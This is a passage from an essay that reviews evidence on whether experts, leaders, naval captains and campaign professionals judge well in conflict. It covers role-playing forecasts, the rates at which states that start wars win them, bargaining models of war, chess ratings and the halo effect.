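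Green and Armstrong blame infrequent practice and poor feedback, much as Kahneman and Klein would. An expert may change jobs before a conflict ends, and opponents leak false information. Someone who predicts an attack may prevent it by acting on the prediction, and so never learn whether the prediction was right.

People's average accuracy was close to chance, but the results for individual conflicts show that they weren't guessing. Nearly three-quarters of the experts were right about the nurses. None of the eight who considered the takeover was right, although a random pick would have been right a quarter of the time. People had definite expectations, which fitted some conflicts and misled them about others. The average therefore depends heavily on how many conflicts with surprising endings the researchers happened to include.

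The test also put experts at a disadvantage, because a specialist on Iraq who didn't know that the country was Iraq could not use any knowledge of Saddam Hussein. The results therefore concern general expertise in conflict, and a diplomat who had spent years in Baghdad might have done better if told the country was Iraq. With only 106 forecasts by experts and 169 by students, the experts' true advantage on these eight conflicts could plausibly have been anything from about −8 to +14 percentage points. The study is evidence against a large general advantage for experts, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

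### Acting out the conflict

Students did much better when they acted out the conflicts instead of thinking about them. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002), each student received a role, a name badge and a description of the dispute, then negotiated in a group, usually for up to an hour. For the nurses' strike, two students played managers, two played union negotiators and one played a mediator, whose help they had to accept if they failed to agree within 30 minutes. The group's decision was its forecast. Eighteen of 22 groups reached the same settlement as the real negotiators.

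Over six conflicts, the role-players were right 64% of the time, compared with 37% for experts in game theory and 28% for people who just read the description and gave their opinion. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) dropped one of these conflicts, in which the opposing side had not been present, and added three, making the eight that Green and Armstrong used. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts in the combined results, which include a larger sample of students than the comparison with experts.

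| Conflict | Chance | Students' opinions | Experts' opinions | Game theorists | Role-playing students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government | 17 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players and team owners | 25 | 13 | 18 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker and supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 38 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel company investment | 33 | 35 | 36 | 22 | 59 |
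| Employee's grievance over pay | 25 | 35 | 31 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria | 33 | 51 | 50 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses and hospital managers | 33 | 64 | 73 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 32 | 31 | 62 |

Students with no special knowledge can outdo experts by role-playing a conflict because none of them has to imagine the whole sequence of moves. Each student only has to respond to what somebody else has just said, and the group discovers the result together. A lone forecaster has to imagine what one side will do, how the other will respond, what the first will do next, and so on. If there are five such steps and the forecaster has an 80% chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting the whole sequence right is only 33%. Green and Armstrong cite research showing that people treat their best guess about each early step as if it were certain, so they don't notice how fast the errors accumulate.

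Taking a side also changes how people see a dispute. In one experiment that Green describes, people who learned which side they would represent before reading about a legal case interpreted the facts in that side's favour, and the two sides disagreed about what a fair judgement would be. Real opponents have the same bias. A neutral expert may predict a reasonable compromise because both positions look weak to them, while two role-players may each become convinced that they are right.

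The conflict that Green later dropped offers a small test of these explanations. A drug company's board had to decide what to do about one of its products, and nobody represented the consumers. Game theorists were right 84% of the time and role-players 76%, so role-playing lost its advantage over game theory in the one case where the two sides didn't meet. But people who gave their opinions were right only 34% of the time, which suggests that taking on a role can help even without an opponent in the room.

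Scott Armstrong, Green's co-author, responded to criticisms of the 2002 study in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002). Some reviewers thought it had too few participants. Armstrong replied that the participants were judging how other people would behave, and that five to 20 experts are enough for such a survey. He accepted that more conflicts would have made the result more convincing, but role-playing was still much more accurate whichever conflict he removed, and its advantage was about the same for easy and hard conflicts. He also doubted that participants had behaved as the researchers hoped, because earlier research suggested that people in experiments care more about looking good than about pleasing researchers. The game theorists had chosen to take part and knew that Green would publish their names, so they had good reason to try. Those who spent longer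 on the task were no more accurate.

These are reasonable answers, but Armstrong was not a neutral judge. He had supplied much of the data and had told Green that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers' concerns. Armstrong himself called for a replication by someone who believed in game theory. Eight conflicts, seven of them not between states, are also a weak basis for conclusions about war. On Iraq and Syria, nine of ten role-playing groups and six of eight game theorists were right, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

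If the result does hold for international conflicts, strategic wargames look more promising, because they need not depend on a designer's theory of how the other side would react. In Green's method, people play the other side, and their reactions turned out to be fairly realistic. But practitioners may not believe what they see. In 1999, executives at a New Zealand electricity company acted out how rival generators would behave in a new market. They ignored the behaviour they saw because it was so different from what they expected, though one of them later said that the exercise "had already foretold the future".

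### Why the results disagree

The three main studies differ in almost everything that could affect accuracy.

| | Friedman | Mandel and Barnes | Green and Armstrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the judgements | Officers and civilian officials | Intelligence analysts for one region | Specialists in conflict, forecasting or the type of dispute |
| What they judged | Mostly present facts, chosen by a researcher | Events that the analysts chose to write about | Decisions in disputes chosen by researchers |
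| How they worked | From memory, in one short survey | With research, and review by a manager | From a short description, in their own time |
| How far ahead | Mostly not at all | Up to about a year | The next major decision |
| Main result | 90% judgements right 57% of the time | 94% on the right side of 50% | 32% right, against 28% by chance |

The last row slightly exaggerates the contrast, because guessing is right half the time when there are two possible answers but much less often when there are three to six. After adjusting for this, the Canadian analysts were 88% of the way from guessing to perfect accuracy, while the experts on conflict were only about 6% of the way.

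The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Analysts can write about what they understand and say that something "might" happen when they are unsure, and such statements aren't scored. Friedman's officials had to put a number on every statement. Survey researchers also have little reason to ask about things everybody knows, and may prefer surprising facts. Green and Armstrong used deadlocked disputes, where either side might give way, which left out the many disputes that are settled earlier and can be predicted without an expert.

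Whether people seem overconfident depends partly on how hard the questions are. People who are right 94% of the time are overconfident only if their average confidence is above 94%, while people who are right 60% of the time are overconfident if they are 70% sure. The same person could therefore seem underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the Canadian analysts were *more* underconfident on the harder questions, when we would expect them to be less so. Mandel and Barnes think that analysts become cautious because they have to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers. Officials who fill in an anonymous survey don't have to defend their answers.

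Review may also have made the Canadian forecasts more accurate. A manager checked each one, and colleagues often commented on it. An effect like this is plausible, because working in teams made forecasters more accurate in the tournament that the Good Judgment Project won. But the American reports went through at least as much consultation and seemed to do badly. Either review isn't enough to make forecasts accurate, or Stastny and Lehner's method made the reports look worse than they were.

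Differences in how far ahead people had to forecast explain only part of the differences in their accuracy. The Canadian analysts were about equally accurate on forecasts for the next six months and on longer ones, though few of their forecasts went beyond a year. Their short horizon could help explain why they beat Tetlock's experts, who often had to forecast several years ahead. But Friedman's officials were overconfident even about the present, and Green and Armstrong's experts failed to predict decisions the parties were about to make.

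None of these studies gave the same people both a quick survey and a long report, so we can't say exactly how much each difference matters. But their findings are compatible, because an intelligence service can be reliable about most of what will happen in a region over the next year while its staff trust their first impressions too much and struggle to predict how a tense confrontation will end. Strategists can't leave out hard questions the way analysts can. A leader considering an ultimatum has to judge whether the other side will give in, which is much closer to the questions in Green and Armstrong's study than to a typical forecast in a Canadian report.

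Good reports help only if leaders use them. Friedman notes that senior members of George W. Bush's administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq and relied on their intuition that American forces could easily stabilise the country afterwards.

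## Do governments, commanders and campaigners choose well?

A government that starts a war picks its enemy and usually the moment, so a competent one should win most of the wars it starts. In *Is War Rational?*, Lindley and Schildkraut looked at the 79 wars between states from 1815 to 1991 that killed at least 1,000 people in battle. They averaged two databases that sometimes differ on who won, and found that the states that started these wars won 55% and lost 30%. The rest ended in draws, compromises or unclear results.

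Starting a war used to work much better than it does now:

| | Wars | Starter won | Starter lost | Draw or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1815–1900 | 32 | 73% | 20% | 6% |
| 1901–1991 | 47 | 43% | 37% | 20% |
| 1946–1991 only | 23 | 33% | 39% | 28% |

Lindley and Schildkraut conclude that miscalculation and misperception now dominate decisions to go to war. They add that states aren't learning, because they start wars at least as often as before.

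The fall is too large to be a fluke. In one of the databases, starters won 25 of 32 wars before 1901 and 8 of 23 after 1945. If their real chances had stayed the same, a gap that wide would appear only about once in a thousand times. Deciding who started a war is hard, and one database names Poland as the initiator of the Second World War because it defines the initiator as the side that took the first military action of any kind. But the fall doesn't depend on that choice. Lindley and Schildkraut tried four other ways of combining the databases' initiators and outcomes, and the starters' success rate fell by between 18 and 28 percentage points in all of them.

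Lindley and Schildkraut describe an older study by Wang and Ray that found a different pattern in great-power wars. The states that started these wars won a little over half of them from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century, 74% in the nineteenth and 67% in the twentieth. So the decline may come mainly from wars between smaller states, although the two studies also used different lists of wars.

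Since 1945, states that started wars have lost slightly more of them than they have won, so choosing the enemy and the moment has brought them no visible advantage. Being much stronger helped only moderately. Over the whole period, states that started wars with at least three times their enemy's strength, measured by factors such as troops, steel production and population, won 62% of the time, compared with about half for other starters.

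A defeat doesn't prove the decision to fight was bad, though. Victory might be worth five times what a government would lose by fighting, while defeat would add no further loss. A government that cares only about the average result should then attack whenever its chance of winning is above 20%, and it would lose many of its wars without having miscalculated. Some leaders also start wars for reasons other than winning on the battlefield. Many historians believe that Anwar Sadat of Egypt attacked Israel in 1973 knowing he could not win militarily, but hoping that international pressure would then help him regain lost territory.

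Lindley and Schildkraut reply that Sadat would have preferred to regain the land by winning the war. No doubt he would, but victory was probably not among his options. His decision to fight should be judged against what he could have achieved by staying at peace.

### Do democracies choose better?

Reiter and Stam (2002) argue in *Democracies at War* that democracies pick their wars better than other governments do, and report that democracies have won more than three-quarters of their wars since 1815. If some kinds of government do reliably pick better, the poor average can't be due only to the unpredictability of war.

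They give two main reasons. The first is that democracies choose their wars more carefully. Elected leaders who lose a war risk losing office, so they start only wars they are confident of winning, while a dictator can often survive a defeat through repression. Elected leaders should also have better information, because journalists and opponents can criticise a plan and officers needn't fear punishment for giving bad news. The second reason is that soldiers from democracies show more initiative in battle.

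In *Democracy and Victory* (2002), the political scientist Michael Desch doubts that democracy explains the victories. Using updated data, he counted 23 wins for democracies in 28 wars (82%) and found that the more democratic side won 36 of 51 wars in a wider set (71%). But these totals include the Second World War as a single democratic victory. In the spring of 1940, Germany defeated Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands, even though together they had somewhat more steel, soldiers and people. The alliance that later beat Germany included the Soviet Union, which was not a democracy. Desch also cites a finding that the stronger side won nearly 71% of wars between states from 1800 to 1998, so being stronger predicted victory about as well as being more democratic did.

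Alexander Downes, another political scientist, had simpler objections to Reiter and Stam's main analysis. It left out draws, although a leader who starts only winnable wars should avoid draws as well as defeats. It also classed every country as a starter or a target, although some countries join a war already under way. *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?* (Downes 2009) included draws and treated joiners separately. Democracies still won somewhat more often than other states, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

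Reiter and Stam replied that Downes had lumped dictatorships together with partly democratic regimes, which they believe do worst. Downes tested this pattern in *Exchange on Democracy and Victory* (Ball, Reiter and colleagues, 2011) and found that it fitted the data no better than a straight line. A moderate democratic advantage could easily go undetected in so few wars, so his results don't rule one out, but they do show that the evidence for it depends on debatable choices about what to count.

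Downes also examined the American decision to escalate in Vietnam in 1965. President Lyndon Johnson's top officials expected a long and costly stalemate, but Johnson chose to fight anyway. Downes argues that he feared withdrawal would cause a backlash and destroy his programme of domestic reforms. If Downes is right, the government forecast the war fairly well, and the pressure of public opinion, which is supposed to keep elected leaders out of bad wars, helped push Johnson into this one. Reiter accepts that the administration was less than confident but regards Vietnam as an exception. Long wars may be another exception, since *Democratic victory and war duration* (2025) notes that democracies appear less likely to win the longer a war lasts.

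All these figures also rest on a narrow idea of victory. Reiter (2010), in *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory*, explains that most databases count as the winner whichever side had better achieved its military goals when the fighting stopped. By that standard Iraq won its war against Kuwait in 1990, although a coalition drove it out a few months later, and Nazi Germany won wars against Poland, Norway and Greece. Reiter defends the standard because scholars would never agree about long-term benefits. For example, the Israeli left may see the Six-Day War of 1967 as a disaster that led to the problems of the occupied territories, while the right sees a victory that made Israel safer. This defence is reasonable, but win rates defined this way measure whether leaders can pick fights that their armies will win. They are little evidence of skill at grand strategy,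 where the aim is to be better off years later.

### Why wars make leaders look worse than they are

Historians often find that both sides went into a war expecting to win, and at least one of them must have been wrong. We can't conclude from this that leaders generally judge their chances badly, because we see their estimates tested only in the disputes that became wars, and those are not a fair sample of all disputes.

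The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that war is a puzzle because it destroys lives and property, so there should nearly always be a peaceful deal that both sides prefer to fighting. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, illustrates this with two states dividing $100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and fighting costs each side $20. War is therefore worth $30 on average to each state, and both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

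Fearon's main explanation for why they sometimes fight anyway is that each side has private information and a reason to lie about it. A state that could hardly endure a war will claim it is ready to fight, in order to get a better deal. A state that really is ready will make the same claim, so its rival can't tell which kind it is facing.

A small extension of Gartzke's example shows what a sensible leader would do about this. Suppose that state A still has a war cost of $20, but B's cost could be anything from $0 to $50, with every value equally likely, and only B knows it. A makes one offer of *x* dollars, and B either accepts or fights. B accepts if the offer is at least as good as war, which happens with probability *x*/50. A's average result is

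$$\frac{x}{50}(100-x)+\left(1-\frac{x}{50}\right)\times 30$$

The first part is what A keeps if B accepts, and the second is what war is worth to A. The total is highest when A offers $35, which gives A $54.50 on average and leads to war 30% of the time. Offering $50 would avoid war completely but leave A with only $50. So a leader who always makes the best possible choice still goes to war in 30% of disputes.

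Each of those wars would look like a blunder afterwards, because A averaged $30 in the wars and got $65 in the peaceful cases, and a slightly more generous offer would have prevented war. Anyone who studied only the wars would conclude that A was a poor negotiator, even though no other policy would have done better overall.

The same selection can make leaders look overconfident. Suppose war costs each side a known $20, but each makes its own estimate of who would win. If A believes it has an 80% chance, it expects $60 from fighting. If B believes it has a 70% chance, it expects $50. No division of $100 can satisfy both, so they fight. With these costs, a deal is impossible only when the two estimates add up to more than 140%. The true chances add up to 100%, so in every war the two sides together overestimate their chances by more than 40 percentage points.

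This would happen even if leaders were too pessimistic as often as they were too optimistic. When both sides are pessimistic, or their errors cancel out, they make a deal and historians don't write about their misjudgement. Wars come from the minority of disputes in which the two sides' errors happen to add up to too much optimism.

Gartzke goes further and argues that researchers will never be very good at predicting which crises become wars. If leaders know that one side has more tanks or cares more about the territory, they will make a deal that reflects this. Only what they don't know can cause a war, so war belongs in the "error term", the statisticians' name for whatever their known causes can't explain. Gartzke compares war to poker, in which nobody would bet if every player always held the same cards and everyone knew what they were.

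If this is right, an expert's failure to foresee a war is weak evidence of incompetence. The war would still be predictable in principle, because someone who had read both governments' secret files might foresee it, but neither ordinary analysts nor the leaders involved can read both sets.

Gartzke's original proof contained a mistake, which Coletta and Gartzke (2003) acknowledged in *Testing War in the Error Term*. According to the proof, A should offer just enough for the average opponent to accept, which would make war and peace equally likely. In the example above, that offer would be $25 and would earn A only $52.50. With the mistake corrected, the probability of war depends on factors such as A's own costs, which researchers may be able to study, so wars need not be as random as coin tosses. Even in the example, though, A can't tell in advance which offers will fail.

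Even with perfect information about the present, a state may also prefer to fight now if a rival is growing stronger and can't credibly promise to behave well later. Gartzke argues that such wars should be rare, because both sides would know how destructive they are likely to be. But he notes that Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began this way.

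More importantly, Gartzke assumes, but doesn't show, that leaders' beliefs are correct on average, and the overconfidence of the officials in Friedman's survey suggests they aren't. *Fortune Favours the Bold* describes exaggerated belief in one's own abilities as a standard finding of psychology, and the exaggeration may be worse in groups and states. If both sides routinely overestimated their chances by 10 percentage points, their estimates would add up to 120% before any ordinary error, and far more disputes would reach the 140% at which a deal becomes impossible. Selection and overconfidence can therefore both occur, and we can't separate their effects using a list of wars.

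Overconfidence may not always harm a state, either. *Fortune Favours the Bold* found in a computer model of war that overconfidence could be an advantage. A state that overestimates its chances will fight some wars it should have avoided, but it will also seize opportunities that a more cautious state would miss.

Selection also makes the fall in starters' success rates harder to interpret. If governments became better at recognising hopeless fights, weak states would give in to strong ones without a war. The remaining wars would be closer contests, and starters would win a smaller share of them because judgement had improved. We might then expect fewer wars, but Lindley and Schildkraut found no decline in how often states start them. However, there are now many more states that could start a war, so each may have become more careful. To find out how well leaders choose, researchers would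 also have to count the attacks that leaders considered and rejected and the threats that worked without fighting, but governments seldom keep public lists of either.

### What a good captain was worth

The economists Hans-Joachim Voth and Guo Xu studied whether it matters who is in command during a war. They looked at the British Royal Navy, where many captains did similar work over long careers. For *Patronage for Productivity*, they collected the battle records of more than 5,800 officers promoted to the top of the navy's hierarchy between 1690 and 1849. Some of these officers were related to someone in charge of promotions, and Voth and Xu wanted to know whether favouritism had produced worse captains.

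Promoting relatives seems to have given the navy better captains. A typical captain captured, burned or sank 0.8 enemy ships a year, according to Voth and Xu's summary on VoxEU, a website where economists present their research. A captain with family connections to the Admiralty, which ran the navy, averaged 1.3, or about 60% more. Voth and Xu conclude that admirals knew which of their relatives were talented and promoted those.

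Well-connected captains may instead have been given faster ships or sent where there were more enemies to catch. The two groups had performed about equally before promotion, which fits this explanation, because more talented officers should have done better then too. But junior officers mostly carry out other people's decisions, so their records may be a poor guide to how they would command.

A later study by Voth and Xu (2025) offers better evidence against favouritism as the explanation. It compares the sons of naval officers with other officers and finds that the sons captured about a third more enemy ships. Better equipment or more favourable assignments did not explain the difference, which also held for sons whose patron had died and could no longer help them. It is hard to rule out every form of favouritism from eighteenth-century records, but these checks make real differences in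 ability a more likely explanation.

The same study used a computer to measure faces in more than 1,000 portraits and found that facial features strongly predicted success in battle. This finding deserves more caution because most officers in the earlier data probably have no surviving portrait, successful officers were more likely to be painted, and a painter who knew the sitter was a hero may have made him look like one.

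Even if the difference between captains is real, the navy could rarely have been sure about any one of them. We can apply the same test as for generals, with a 5% chance that an average captain passes and an 80% chance that a better one does. If captures happen independently, telling a captain who averages 1.3 a year from one who averages 0.8 takes

$$\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.8}+0.842\sqrt{1.3}}{1.3-0.8}\right)^2\approx 24$$

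years in command. Voth and Xu could detect the gap only because they had thousands of careers to compare. An admiral who had watched a nephew grow up may have known things about him that would take decades to appear in his record.

Captains chasing enemy ships also had unusually good conditions for developing and showing skill. They met similar situations repeatedly, learned the results within hours or days, and could often refuse fights that looked unpromising. These conditions are close to what Kahneman and Klein require for trustworthy intuition. But counting captures measures only tactical success. A captain who spent the war escorting merchant ships might serve Britain very well without capturing any enemy ships.

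The results also don't show that captains learned their skill from experience. Voth and Xu found that sons of successful officers were more likely to join the navy and to be promoted, so part of the difference comes from who became an officer. These sons may have inherited useful traits or picked up knowledge at home. Either would make some captains better than others, but only the second is learning, and neither shows that 20 years at sea improved anyone's judgement.

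Popular rankings of generals are much less reliable than this. Their compilers typically estimate how many battles a general should have won, given the size of the armies, and credit the general with any victories beyond that. But the extra victories could equally come from better-trained soldiers, better weapons, good subordinates or luck. Ancient and medieval writers also often exaggerated the size of the defeated army, which makes the winner look more skilled. And generals who lose their first battles rarely fight many more, so a long record partly reflects early luck.

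### Can professionals tell which messages persuade?

Political campaigns pay consultants a lot of money for advice on what to say to voters. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, tested whether these professionals have good intuitions about what persuades people. They asked both members of the public and people who worked for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations to predict how effective 172 campaign messages on 21 political issues would be.

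Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) reports that the professionals did no better than the public. Joshua Kalla told the magazine Cosmos that neither group was particularly accurate, and the magazine adds that neither did much better than random guessing. Experience in politics seems to have taught people almost nothing about predicting which messages persuade, whereas Tetlock's political experts at least did far better than undergraduates.

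One likely reason is that campaigners can learn little about any single message from an election result, especially when the other side's professionals may have cancelled out its effect. A consultant whose candidate wins will probably be hired again whether or not the message worked.

The differences between messages may also be too small to notice without an experiment. Suppose one advertisement wins over 52% of the people who see it and another wins over 50%. In the simplest kind of experiment, a campaign would have to show each advertisement to about 7,700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A consultant who relies on conversations with voters could go a whole career without learning which advertisement was better.

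Political professionals may still have skills that the study didn't test. All the messages were campaign messages, so someone may already have thrown out the worst ones, and skill at doing that would not appear in the results. Professionals also decide where to spend money, which voters to contact and when to attack an opponent. They may be good at some of these tasks but unable to tell which of two decent messages is more persuasive, which would be another case of fractionated expertise.

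Campaigns have begun to get the feedback they lacked. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 on a commercial testing platform. The experiments covered 617 advertisements from 51 campaigns and had more than 500,000 respondents. That is about 800 people per advertisement on average, which is enough to identify an unusually good or bad one but usually not to distinguish two that differ by a couple of percentage points. More careful designs, such as those that adjust for what people believed beforehand, can detect smaller differences with the same number of people.

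A campaign doesn't need good intuitions if it can test its advertisements and run the one that wins. Frequent testing might also improve the staff's intuitions. The best way to find out would be to compare consultants who have seen hundreds of test results with equally experienced colleagues who have seen none. If Kahneman and Klein are right, and there is some lasting pattern in what persuades people, the first group should have clearly better intuitions. If it didn't, the most likely explanation would be that what works changes too much from one issue or election to the next.

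### Where skill shows up

Of these groups, the naval captains, who acted often and soon saw the results, show the clearest sign of skill. Campaign professionals also act often, but they seldom see what any one message achieved, and their predictions were close to guesswork. The record on decisions to go to war is too ambiguous to judge. Those who started wars since 1945 have had poor results, but leaders who chose as well as anyone could might have a similar record, because the disputes they handled best would never have become wars.

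## Does poor prediction show poor strategy?

Much of the evidence about human judgement in war and politics comes from forecasts, many of which were bad. These failures may suggest that people are also bad strategists. *Is Strategy an Illusion?* (2000), by the political scientist Richard Betts, defines strategy as a plan for using military means to achieve political ends. Any such plan contains a forecast, because it assumes that the means will produce the ends. Betts answers sceptics who argue that war is too complex and uncertain for effective strategy to be possible. He replies to ten of their objections, and concludes that the prospects of successfully carrying out any particular strategy are "weak at best".

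That conclusion is about how hard the task is, not how good people are at it. Bad forecasts also don't prove that people are bad strategists, for four reasons. Strategists can act as well as predict, the results of an even contest don't show how skilled either side is, armies rely on more than intuition, and researchers have often held forecasters to a very high standard.

### Acting without knowing what comes next

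After France fell in 1940, Churchill's government refused to seek terms with Hitler. Its military chiefs hoped that blockade and bombing would wreck the German economy, which they wrongly believed was already under severe strain. Britain ended up on the winning side largely because Germany attacked the Soviet Union and the United States entered the war. The decision may still have been good despite the bad forecast, because by fighting on Britain could still benefit from events it could not foresee, while a peace treaty might have been hard to undo.

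In *What Makes Strategic Decisions Different*, Rosenzweig (2013) sorts decisions by whether people can influence the outcome and whether they have to beat a rival. A voter only has to pick the candidate they prefer, but a candidate has to raise money, recruit volunteers and win over voters while an opponent tries to do the same. Rosenzweig, who teaches business strategy, argues that most research on decisions concerns choices like the voter's, because experimenters can easily compare people's answers when nobody can affect the result. The forecasting studies have the same limitation, since the volunteers who forecast whether Assad would stay in power could do nothing to affect the outcome.

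Strategists can also prepare for several outcomes without knowing which is coming. Suppose an enemy is equally likely to attack in the north or the south, and the defending commander has no idea which. A force sent entirely to one side before the attack will hold 95% of the time if the commander guesses right and 20% if not, or 57.5% on average. If the force waits at a crossroads and moves when the attack begins, it will arrive late but hold 80% of the time. Committing early would be better only if the commander could predict the direction correctly more than 80% of the time, so a commander who cannot forecast at all but waits does better than a fairly good forecaster who commits early.

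But leaders can't always wait. A navy has to order ships years before it knows whom it will fight, and a government can't partly invade a country to see how the population reacts. The less a leader can adjust after making a decision, the more the decision depends on the original forecast.

Rosenzweig also defends overconfidence, at least in contests that people can influence. He thinks that only those whose commitment is "by some definitions excessive" will be in a position to win, though he adds that wild optimism doesn't reliably bring success. His article offers little evidence for this defence, and many losers may have been just as committed. Even if he is right, confidence helps people carry out a plan much more than it helps them choose one. A general may need to inspire the troops before a battle, but still needs an honest estimate of the odds when planning it. Rosenzweig himself praises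 people who can analyse coolly before and after an event and commit fully during it.

### Two equal players

Chess ratings show how highly skilled people can produce results that nobody can predict. The international chess federation, FIDE, gives a close approximation to its rating tables in *Some comments on the Rating system*:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

Here *D* is a player's rating minus the opponent's, and *P* is the share of the points the player should expect, with a draw counting as half a point. Two of the world's best players, both rated 2800, should each expect 50% when they play each other. Either of them should expect about 99.7% against a club player rated 1800, where *D* is 1,000. The table in the current FIDE regulations (2023) rounds the higher-rated player's expected score to 100% for any gap above 735 points.

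Real games roughly follow the formula. Sonas (2011), in *The Elo rating system*, examined 1.54 million games and found that favourites score slightly less than the formula predicts. Players with a 240-point advantage, for example, scored about 76% instead of the predicted 80%. Sonas suggests multiplying every rating gap by five-sixths, which would reduce the 99.7% to about 99.2%. In his data, players 700 to 900 points ahead typically scored between 98% and 100%.

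If we ignore draws, a forecaster who knows only the ratings of two 2800-rated chess players can't do better than give each a 50% chance of winning, which earns a Brier score of 0.25. Their games are hard to predict even though both play very well. Wars may also tend to be between evenly matched sides, since disputes in which one side is obviously stronger often end without a fight. So even when an expert can't predict who will win a war, both governments may be competent.

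An expert who can't predict the winner may also be watching two incompetent players, because two evenly matched beginners should each expect to win half the time. In chess, we can tell masters from beginners because ratings are linked through games between players of many different strengths. We have few such comparisons for generals, because they seldom fight amateurs who command equally good armies.

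Luck can hide skill too. Suppose chance events such as weather or disease decide half of all battles, favoring each side equally often, and skill decides the rest. A commander as superior to the enemy as a 2800-rated chess player is to an 1800-rated one would then win only 75% of battles, which corresponds to a gap of 193 points in FIDE's table. If luck decided four battles in five, the same commander would win 60%, which corresponds to a gap of only 72 points. So we can't tell from the win rate alone whether a general who wins 60% of even battles is slightly better than the opposition in a contest of skill or vastly better in a contest that luck usually decides.

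### Staffs, supplies and records

Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to judgements that come to mind at once. But people do much of the work in a war by calculating, looking things up and writing things down. In *Total Generalship* (2022), the historian Bret Devereaux examines what pre-modern generals could see, whom they could communicate with and how well those people could follow orders. He points out that a plan isn't perfect if nobody can communicate or execute it. An army can improve its maps, signals and food supply without getting better at predicting how the war will end.

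Institutions can also learn from far more cases than any one person sees. No general will fight the roughly 150 evenly matched battles needed to show that they win 60% of the time. An army needs about as many trials to learn whether a method of attack raises the success rate from 50% to 60%, but 100 battalions could carry them out in a few weeks. If the battalions report their results honestly, the army can find the answer by counting them, without relying on anyone's intuition.

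A training centre can provide practice that war doesn't. strategy+business describes the psychologist Anders Ericsson's explanation for why amateur golfers stop improving. In a normal round, every shot is different and the player gets only one try at it. Someone who takes five or ten shots from the same spot gets more feedback and can start to adjust. A commander in a campaign is like the golfer playing a round, but a training centre can run the same river crossing ten times.

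These advantages are greatest for things that happen often. An army may have records of thousands of river crossings, but no foreign ministry has records of 100 comparable decisions about whether to confront a nuclear power. Organisations also add failures, and some of Betts's objections to strategy concern what happens to a plan when a bureaucracy carries it out. Kahneman and Klein note that doubts and objections tend to fade as an organisation commits to a major plan. They recommend the premortem partly because people think of more criticisms when told that the plan has already failed. Institutions make people better at supplying and fighting a war, but there is much less reason to think they improve decisions about whether to start one.

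### Better than whom?

Whether experts look competent also depends on what researchers compare them with. Kahneman's school usually compares them with a model that makes the best possible use of the available information. If a formula using a few of the same facts does better on new cases, the expert has fallen short. Klein's school compares professionals with one another and relies on their colleagues' opinions. If firefighters say a fire would have spread less under a different captain, that captain counts as an expert.

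Kahneman and Klein point out that experienced clinicians can be better than novices and still worse than a formula. Tetlock's political experts likewise predicted better than undergraduates but worse than statistical models. People who cite only the comparison with the models make the experts look hopeless, although most professionals would look bad by that standard.

The more lenient standard is less reliable when colleagues have few cases to judge from. They can judge a fire captain fairly well if they have watched many captains fight similar fires, but they have much less evidence about a prime minister who has fought one war, and may simply infer skill from victory.

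### Strategy still needs some forecasts

A strategist can avoid predicting the next ten years, but has to predict what each option would probably lead to. These are conditional forecasts, such as "if we send an ultimatum, they will back down". Even the commander at the crossroads needed them. Waiting was the better choice only because the force could hold 80% of the time after arriving late. If the commander had believed this and it was false, waiting might have lost the battle.

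The best argument for inferring poor strategy from poor prediction comes from Green and Armstrong's study, in which experts were barely better than chance at predicting what the parties to a conflict would do. Their task was very close to the one leaders face before an ultimatum, except that leaders can ask questions, make private offers and change their minds when the first reply arrives.

Conditional forecasts are also harder to learn from than ordinary ones. A government that sends an ultimatum never finds out how the other side would have responded to a concession.

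However, a good decision doesn't always require an accurate probability. Suppose a leader is as overconfident as the officials in Friedman's survey and puts the chance of winning a war at 90% when it is really 57%. If defeat would be as bad as victory would be good, fighting makes sense whenever the chance of winning is above 50%, so the mistake does no harm. If defeat would be twice as bad as victory would be good, the chance has to be above 67%, and the leader will start a war that is not worth fighting. Overconfidence is therefore most harmful when failure would be very damaging, as it often is when one country invades another.

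Later writers have also disagreed about how much foresight strategy allows. According to the website Classics of Strategy, Lawrence Freedman is quite sceptical in his history of the subject, while Hal Brands considers grand strategy extremely difficult but essential to attempt. Brands may well be right, but Betts's sceptics could agree that every government needs a strategy and still expect most strategies to fail, since the need for one is no evidence that anybody is good at making one.

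### How luck becomes a reputation

People often judge a leader's qualities by the results, which weakens the usual reply to this scepticism, that there have been great strategists such as Napoleon or Bismarck. Psychologists call this the halo effect, in which a general impression colours judgements about particular traits. Rosenzweig's *The halo effect, and other managerial delusions*, published in McKinsey Quarterly, discusses the effect in business. When Cisco was growing fast in the late 1990s, journalists and researchers praised its strategy, its handling of acquisitions and its attention to customers. After the technology bubble burst, many of the same people criticised it for all three, although the company had hardly changed.

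Rosenzweig advises managers to ask what they would think of a company if they didn't know how it was performing. This is good advice but hard to follow. Collins, in *Rosenzweig's The Halo Effect*, complains that Rosenzweig himself approves of Robert Rubin's support for the rescue of Mexico in the 1995 peso crisis because the rescue turned out well. Historians have the same difficulty with Churchill. If Hitler had not attacked the Soviet Union, Churchill's decision to fight on might now look like stubbornness, even though he would have made it with the same information.

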